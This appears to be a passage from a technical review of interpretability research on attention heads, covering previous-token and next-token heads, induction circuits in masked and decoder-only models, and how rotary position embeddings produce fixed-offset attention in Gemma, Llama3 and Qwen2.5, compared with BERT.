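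An intervention in Llama2-7B shows more directly that attention combines the pieces of a word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that are normally a single token, split them in two, and compared the late-layer vector at the last piece with the vector for the whole word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 when "poor" was split into "po" + "or", but only 0.48 when "error" was split into "err" + "or".

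The two words share their last piece, so the difference must come from the first. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on the badly reconstructed word but replaced the second attention layer's output at the last piece with the output from the well reconstructed word. On average, this moved the final vector towards that of the well reconstructed word by 53% of the gap. Three heads together accounted for 39%. A similar replacement in ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure.

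Attention supplies only the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter compared words with the same first piece and different last pieces, replacing the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while replacing the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. The feed-forward layer apparently combines the two pieces into a representation of the word.

The three heads may be previous-token heads. Replacing their queries, keys or attention weights made almost no difference, and nearly all the effect came from the values at the first piece. A head that attends at a fixed offset would produce this result, because its weights stay the same when the words change. But a two-piece input contains only a start marker and the two pieces, so it can't distinguish a head that attends to the previous token from one that attends to any earlier word piece. There is a further hint in words with up to six pieces, where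 the middle pieces pass information along in stages, as they would have to if the heads attended only one token back.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models. Models with rotary position embedding needed 1 to 5 layers to join the pieces, and models with learned position vectors needed 5 to 10. BERT also has learned position vectors, so it might need several layers too. But it has an advantage because its next-token heads can carry information about "less" back to "flight", so either piece could come to represent the whole word.

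Copying whole words seems to involve a second kind of induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that attend to the ends of multi-token words and help with tasks such as translating single words. They work alongside token-level induction heads, which copy text exactly through the basic circuit with its previous-token head. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages instead of copying them word for word. The word-level heads presumably rely on vectors in which earlier layers have already combined each word's tokens.

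### Similar circuits in masked models

A circuit of this kind would have to work differently in BERT. GPT-2's induction heads make their queries from the current word, but the word BERT has to predict is usually masked. Every masked position starts with the same marker, so information for the query has to come from neighbouring tokens.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, found such a circuit in small masked diffusion models. Like BERT, these models learn to fill in masked words and can attend in both directions, but the share of masked tokens varies from almost none to all of them. Catruna and Radoi trained versions with one, two and three attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

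In "dogs chase cats and dogs [MASK] cats", the circuit can find the missing word using either the word before it or the word after it. A previous-token head copies "dogs" to the positions of "chase" and [MASK], and a next-token head copies "cats" to both. Induction heads in the next layer match these copies, attend from [MASK] to "chase" and raise the score of "chase" as the missing word. The copied words contribute to both the queries and the keys, whereas the standard circuit in decoder-only models mainly needs them for the keys.

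Catruna and Radoi repeated a sequence of 256 random tokens, masked some tokens in one copy and measured how much the repetition improved the log probability of the right answer. Two-layer models gained about 4.1 nats, which makes the right answer roughly 60 times as probable, while one-layer models gained almost nothing. The two-layer models' gain was nearly the same whether the intact copy came before or after the masked one.

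They then replaced single heads with their average outputs, in versions of the models from which they had removed layer normalisation. The table gives the range over three training runs.

| Model | Gain from repetition (nats) | Drop without the previous-token head | Drop without the next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 3.54–3.88 | 2.07–2.47 | 1.62–2.11 |
| Three layers | 4.51–4.73 | 3.00–3.30 | 2.16–3.30 |

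In another test, the left neighbour of the mask pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another, and the models gave both answers nearly the same probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the right neighbour's answer, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the left neighbour's.

When only the left context near the mask was visible, the two-layer masked model gained 2.23 nats, less than the 3.46 nats gained by a matching left-to-right model. When both sides were visible, the masked model gained 4.39 nats. Next-token heads therefore give masked models an advantage that left-to-right models can't have.

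These are direct tests of fixed-offset heads, but they use random sequences and models far simpler than BERT. Larger models trained on masked tokens exist for proteins, where each token is an amino acid. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how two of these models recover a masked amino acid from a repeated segment. In one of them, ESM-3, 149 of 1,152 heads consistently mattered for segments that repeat with small changes. Of these, 99 attended at fixed offsets (not always to a direct neighbour), 43 favoured particular amino acids and the remaining 7 were induction heads.

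The link between fixed-offset heads and induction heads was less direct than in the small models. The fixed-offset heads scored 1.56 for their influence on induction heads and 4.18 for their influence on feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers scored 2.02 for their influence on induction heads. Pomerants and colleagues averaged these scores over all pairs of components, which could hide a few strong connections between individual heads. Still, much of the positional information seems to pass through feed-forward layers before reaching induction heads.

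*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that during BERT's training, heads that attend to grammatically linked words appear abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, and the model's grammatical abilities follow. This resembles the sudden appearance of induction heads in decoder-only models. Many linked words are neighbours, so some of these heads may also attend at fixed offsets, but the result concerns grammar rather than copying.

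### An experiment for BERT

No published study seems to have tested whether BERT's own fixed-offset heads feed later heads in this way. Researchers could apply the method used for the small masked models to BERT-base almost unchanged. They could give the model repeated random sequences of up to 128 tokens, mask one token and measure how much better it predicts that token than in sequences without repetition. Varying the distance between the copies would rule out heads that simply attend a fixed number of tokens away.

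If BERT shows a gain, the next step would be to disable the four previous-token and five next-token heads, individually and together, and compare the drop with the drop from disabling other heads in the same layers. BERT has next-token heads from layer 1 and previous-token heads from layer 2, so an induction head that uses both could appear in layer 3 at the earliest.

A drop alone wouldn't prove that the heads work together, because removing nine heads could disturb the model in other ways. A stricter test would change the fixed-offset heads' output only where it enters the queries and keys of a suspected induction head. The protein results suggest also testing the route through feed-forward layers. Researchers would also need to run the test on ordinary text, such as a passage that repeats a rare name, because random tokens are unlike anything in BERT's training data.

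In earlier ablations, BERT could lose a few fixed-offset heads without doing worse on MNLI. This leaves the question open, because judging whether one sentence follows from another may require little exact copying.

### What broad heads might contribute

The role of broad heads in decoder-only models is less clear. Vig and Belinkov found a head in GPT-2's first layer that spreads its attention evenly, but they didn't disable it. Chen and colleagues disabled high-entropy heads in Qwen3-0.6B but didn't trace what later heads do with the output.

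Because of the causal mask, an even average in GPT-2 covers only the text up to the current token, so it changes from token to token, unlike in BERT. The first token's share shrinks from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, which gives later layers some information about position.

The closest evidence for a specific job comes from the masked diffusion models. Catruna and Radoi trained a linear probe to estimate the share of input tokens that were masked from the vector at a single position. The probe failed on the input vectors but explained 82% to 91% of the variance after the first attention layer. The models also used this information. Masking more distant tokens made predictions less certain, and inserting the signal for heavy masking into a lightly masked input reproduced about 40% of that effect on average.

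A head that spreads its attention evenly could supply this signal, because if 30% of the tokens are masked, 30% of its average comes from the mask marker. But the intervention changed a direction in the layer's combined output, so it doesn't show which heads are responsible. The signal would be less useful in BERT, since its training replaces about 12% of tokens with the marker in every input.

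## Positional heads in models with rotary position embeddings

BERT adds position vectors only at the input, so its later heads depend on the position information that remains after the earlier layers. Most current decoder-only models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead. RoPE rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles proportional to position, so a head in the last layer gets position information as directly as one in the first.

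### Rotation in one block

RoPE divides each query and key into blocks of two numbers and treats each block as an arrow in a plane. Suppose that in one block, the query of token $i$ has length $\lVert q \rVert$ and angle $a$, and the key of token $j$ has length $\lVert k \rVert$ and angle $b$. RoPE turns the query by $i\theta$ and the key by $j\theta$, where $\theta$ is a fixed angle for that block. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so the block adds

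$$\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert k \rVert \cos\big(\theta(i-j) + a - b\big)$$

to the attention logit, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The positions enter only through their difference. If "dogs" and "chase" move from positions 2 and 3 to positions 102 and 103, both arrows turn by an extra $100\,\theta$ and the angle between them stays the same. The words can still affect the logit, because they help determine the lengths and the starting angles.

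A head in Qwen2.5-7B has 64 such blocks. The fastest block rotates by one radian (about 57°) per token, and each later block rotates more slowly than the one before it. The slowest takes about five million tokens to complete a full turn.

### Slash-dominant heads in three models

Cheng and colleagues looked for fixed-offset heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three decoder-only models with RoPE. They call a head slash-dominant at distance $\Delta$ if its offset score for offset $-\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold.

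They set the threshold at 0.1 and used 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a collection of long-document tasks, cutting each prompt to 6,000 tokens. They left out attention involving the first four positions, which tend to attract a lot of weight. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.001, far below the threshold, but a head can pass while giving 90% of its attention to other tokens.

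The table counts the heads in their published lists. They call the lists complete in one place but say elsewhere that more heads exist, so the counts are best treated as minimums.

| Offset | Gemma-7B (448 heads) | Llama3-8B (1,024 heads) | Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| -1 (previous token) | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| -2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| -3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| -4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

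A head can appear in several rows. Head 1 in Gemma's first layer is listed for offsets -1 to -4, and scores 0.302 at -2, 0.197 at -3 and 0.101 at -4. It spreads its attention over several recent tokens, so it is a local head but not strictly a fixed-offset head. In the published scores, 0.302 is the highest for any head at offsets -2 to -4. Heads that focus sharply on one token attend either to the current token or to the one before it.

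### The same heads on random tokens

Cheng and colleagues tested whether these patterns depend on the text by running the models on 500 prompts made of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Most slash-dominant heads kept at least half their original score.

The next table shows the three highest-scoring previous-token heads in each model, with layers and heads numbered from 0. The query and key columns give the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along a single direction, which is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. The last column gives the score on ordinary text after Cheng and colleagues stopped some of the fastest blocks from rotating.

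| Model | Layer, head | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Queries along one direction | Keys along one direction | Some fast blocks unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0, 7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 0.043 |
| Gemma | 19, 13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.282 |
| Gemma | 13, 3 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.914 | 0.274 |
| Llama3 | 0, 2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.957 | 0.860 | 0.114 |
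| Llama3 | 14, 26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 | 0.077 |
| Llama3 | 1, 20 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.978 | 0.838 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 | 21, 15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.712 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5 | 13, 13 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 0.952 | 0.699 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0, 6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.120 |

Eight of the nine heads attend to the previous token more in random token sequences than in ordinary text, so they don't need meaningful words to find it. For example, Gemma's head 13 in layer 19 gives the previous token 74% of its attention in random sequences but only 36% in real documents, where something in the text apparently draws some of its attention to other tokens.

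Cheng and colleagues conclude that slash dominance is intrinsic to the model architecture. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the pattern comes from the trained model rather than the prompt. All heads in a model share one architecture, but most are not listed as slash-dominant, so the learned weights must determine which ones are.

### Why the queries and keys hardly vary

In all three models, either the queries or the keys of slash-dominant heads lie mostly along one direction before rotation, with an average share above 0.9 for at least one of the two. The vectors entering these heads are much more varied. In layer 14 of Llama3, for example, it takes 400 directions to account for 95% of their squared length, but only one for the queries of head 26.

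The head's matrices must therefore remove most of the differences between tokens. Cheng and colleagues examined how this happens in the first layer, where the input is only word vectors. In Gemma and Llama3, the word vectors lie roughly on a cone, so they all make a similar angle with a common axis. The query and key matrices of these heads strongly amplify that axis. In Gemma, the words' components along the amplified direction vary by only 4% to 8% of their mean, compared with more than nine times their mean along a random direction.

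Qwen2.5 gets a similar result from the constant biases in its queries and keys. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large biases make the keys or queries nearly identical. Their measurements support this, but they also write that the vectors computed from the words are much longer than the biases, which seems to reverse the comparison. In the seven first-layer heads they report, the key biases have lengths of 109 to 467, while the word-dependent parts have lengths of 7 to 10. The difference is smaller for queries, where the biases are only 1.3 to 3 times as long as the word-dependent parts in six of the seven heads.

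In Qwen2.5, RoPE rotates the key bias together with the rest of the key, so the bias's contribution to the attention score changes with distance. Two constant vectors, one for all queries and one for all keys, are enough to make a previous-token head. In BERT, a key bias can't make attention depend on position because it cancels in the softmax.

### How a sum of cosines peaks at the previous token

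If the queries and keys are the same for every token, the lengths and starting angles in each block are constants. The logit is then a sum of cosines that depends only on distance:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{l} A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

$A_l$ is the product of the two lengths in block $l$, and $\varphi_l$ is the difference between the starting angles. For a previous-token head, every cosine should peak at $i - j = 1$. This requires $\varphi_l = -\theta_l$, which means the key starts one step ahead of the query in each block.

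The table shows what each of three blocks adds to the logit. The blocks turn by 90°, 30° and 10° per token, and all have $A_l = 1$.

| Offset | 0 | -1 | -2 | -3 | -4 | -5 | -37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° block | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | -1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° block | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | -0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10° block | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
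| Logit | 1.85 | 3.00 | 1.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1.27 | 3.00 |

When the head can attend to six tokens (offsets 0 to -5), the previous token gets half the attention. If the queries and keys double in norm, every $A_l$ becomes 4 and its share rises to 98%.

The previous token's logit is 1.15 higher than the current token's, and 1.00 of that comes from the fastest block. The slowest block contributes only 0.02, because it barely rotates between neighbouring tokens.

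Cheng and colleagues found the same imbalance in real heads. They divided the blocks into fast, medium and slow thirds and stopped six blocks at a time from rotating. Stopping six fast blocks lowered the score of Gemma's best previous-token head from 0.904 to 0.043, while stopping six medium or six slow blocks lowered it only to 0.902. The heads in Llama3 and Qwen2.5 behaved similarly. The exceptions were Gemma's other two heads, whose scores each fell slightly and by almost exactly the same amount whichever third was affected.

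Barbero and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about Gemma-7B in *Round and Round We Go!* (2025). According to Cheng and colleagues, that paper showed that the model uses high rotary frequencies for positional heads and low ones to carry information about meaning.

The formula is only an approximation for many heads, since it is exact only when both queries and keys are constant. For Qwen2.5's two previous-token heads, in layers 13 and 21, about 30% of the keys' squared length lies outside the main direction. Some words can therefore receive more attention than others at the same distance, which may be why these heads score lower on ordinary text than on random tokens.

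### What training provably produces

Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can create a previous-token head in a much simpler model, which has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. Training changes only part of the query matrices. Each prompt contains a series of inputs, each followed directly by its label, and ends with an input whose label the model has to predict. The same linear function generates all the input-label pairs in a prompt.

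The proof assumes that every token's vector contains the same fixed component, an idealised version of the cone, and that the first-layer head can use only this component. It also assumes that the cosines acting on this component add up to a sharp pulse, high at distance 0 and nearly constant at all other distances up to the length of the prompt. The blocks that act on the rest of the vector must rotate very slowly.

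Under these conditions, gradient descent trains the first-layer head to give the previous token a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a prompt of $N$ tokens. The second layer then learns to find earlier copies of the last input and use their labels, which completes an induction circuit.

The theorem shows that the conditions are sufficient, but they largely determine where the first-layer head attends, because the head can't respond to content and the task rewards attention one token back. Cheng and colleagues note that the same argument would produce a different offset if the labels were further from their inputs. Their proof is more informative about how RoPE can support a sharp offset than about why a large model trained on ordinary text develops one.

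### Slowly changing queries and keys

A weaker condition is enough to produce diagonal patterns in general. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, assume only that each query is close to the next one and each key is close to the next one. If neither changes by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ per step, then

$$|s_{i+1,\,j+1} - s_{ij}| \le C\varepsilon$$

for some constant $C$. Moving both tokens one place forward leaves their distance unchanged, so RoPE adds no difference, and only the small changes in query and key remain. Logits therefore change slowly along each diagonal. In one Qwen2.5 head with a strong diagonal, the self-similarity was 0.99 for queries and 0.96 for keys.

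This condition allows queries and keys to drift over a long text, whereas Cheng and colleagues' formula treats them as constant throughout. However, it doesn't determine whether any diagonal is brightest, or which one. For example, a broad head with short, constant queries and keys also meets it. An explanation of a previous-token head must also show that the cosines add up to a peak at distance 1.

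Yang and colleagues say their explanation doesn't depend only on high frequencies. In one of their examples, the largest component of the key belongs to a block that takes about 2.4 million tokens to make a full turn, and the attention map has a single diagonal. A block that slow adds almost the same amount to the attention score of every nearby token, so the diagonal probably comes from smaller components in faster blocks, which would agree with Barbero and colleagues.

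The speed of the dominant block affects whether the diagonal repeats. When Yang and colleagues moved the large component to faster blocks, parallel diagonals appeared. By their formula, the spacing between diagonals is the number of tokens in one full turn of the dominant block, which is 9.7 for one of the blocks they tried and 18.5 for another.

They also used the similarity of successive queries to help decide which layers to remove from a model. With 28% of Llama-3.1-8B removed, the average score on four tasks was 59.1, compared with 53.5 for an existing method. This result doesn't show how much previous-token heads matter, because heads that always attend to the first token also have stable queries.

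### Unwanted diagonals far from the current token

In the three-block example, the logit at offset -37 is as high as at offset -1, because each block makes a whole number of turns between the two offsets. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *WavePrune* that some form of repetition is unavoidable. If all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many distances have logits arbitrarily close to the highest one, whatever the frequencies.

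This suggests a different interpretation of some of Cheng and colleagues' other results, though it doesn't contradict their proof, whose pulse condition only has to hold within the length of the prompt. They also searched for patterns at distances of 500 to 5,000 tokens, with the threshold lowered to 0.001, and found them in Llama3 and Qwen2.5. They interpreted these as slash-dominant heads that work the same way as those with short offsets. But one head in Llama3's first layer is listed at 46 different distances. It seems unlikely that the model needs information from all of them, and accidental repetition would be a simpler explanation.

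Du and colleagues tested this interpretation by ignoring each block's contribution at distances beyond its first full turn. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, a previous-token head had also spread some attention over many distant diagonals. The change removed those diagonals and left the head's attention near the current token intact. Applying the change to the whole model raised its score on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, from 35.7 to 40.0, and four of the five models tested improved. The change affected every head, so the gain can't be attributed to previous-token heads alone, but the distant repetitions seem mostly unnecessary.

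### Comparison with BERT

| | BERT-base | Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of position information | Learned vectors, added at the input | Rotation of queries and keys in every layer |
| Available offsets | Earlier and later tokens | Current and earlier tokens |
| Layers with previous-token heads | 2, 4, 7 and 8 of 12 | From the first layer to the last |
| Effect of words | Position has to outweigh the word terms in the logit | Most heads keep their offset on random tokens |
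| Threshold | Above 0.5 | At least 0.1 |
| Input length | At most 128 tokens | 6,000 tokens |

BERT's position-position term is at best approximately Toeplitz, whereas in a rotary model the part of the logit that comes from a shared query and a shared key is exactly Toeplitz. The model only has to learn suitable lengths and starting angles, which work equally well anywhere in the text.

The words play a similar role in both kinds of model. In a rotary model, variation between queries or between keys adds terms to the attention scores that depend on the words, and a head can keep to a fixed offset only if those terms stay small. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fixed-offset heads could be more sensitive to context in models that add sine and cosine position vectors only at the input. They didn't test this, and BERT's position vectors are learned, but running BERT on random tokens would be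 a simple way to test its nine heads too.

The counts cannot be compared directly because the thresholds differ, and the different input lengths complicate the comparison further. Suppose a head gives the previous token a logit 5.1 higher than all the others, which are equal. In a decoder-only model, the previous token's attention weight is 0.10 when averaged over the rows of a 6,000-token prompt. In BERT, with 128 tokens, it is 0.56. The same head would therefore just about reach either threshold, although 0.1 looks much more lenient.

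At a threshold of 0.5 for all the models, the published scores give one previous-token head in Gemma, two in Llama3 and at least three in Qwen2.5, compared with four in BERT-base. BERT has far fewer heads in total, but its inputs were short, which makes high scores easier to reach, so we can't tell from these counts whether sharp previous-token heads have become rarer.

Depth is easier to compare. The rotary models have heads above the 0.1 threshold even in their last layer, where BERT has none above 0.5. The contrast is smaller at the stricter threshold, where the deepest of the six remaining heads is about 80% of the way through Qwen2.5 and BERT's deepest is two thirds of the way through. RoPE supplies position information to every layer, which would make late previous-token heads easier to form, but measuring the difference would require BERT's scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

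### Next-token heads in recent bidirectional models

The causal mask rules out next-token heads in Gemma, Llama3 and Qwen2.5, but RoPE itself works equally well in both directions. Next-token heads are therefore possible in ModernBERT, which uses RoPE and lets tokens attend to both sides. Its local layers may also make it easier to keep attention focused on a single offset. With a window of 128 tokens, a logit advantage of 5.1 over the other tokens gives a neighbour more than half the attention, however long the text is.

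Catruna and Radoi found next-token heads in masked diffusion models with at most three layers, so their results don't show how common such heads are in ModernBERT or in a large masked diffusion model such as LLaDA. Computing offset scores for the previous and next tokens in these larger models would measure this. Using 128-token inputs and a threshold of 0.5 would make the counts comparable with BERT's five next-token and four previous-token heads.
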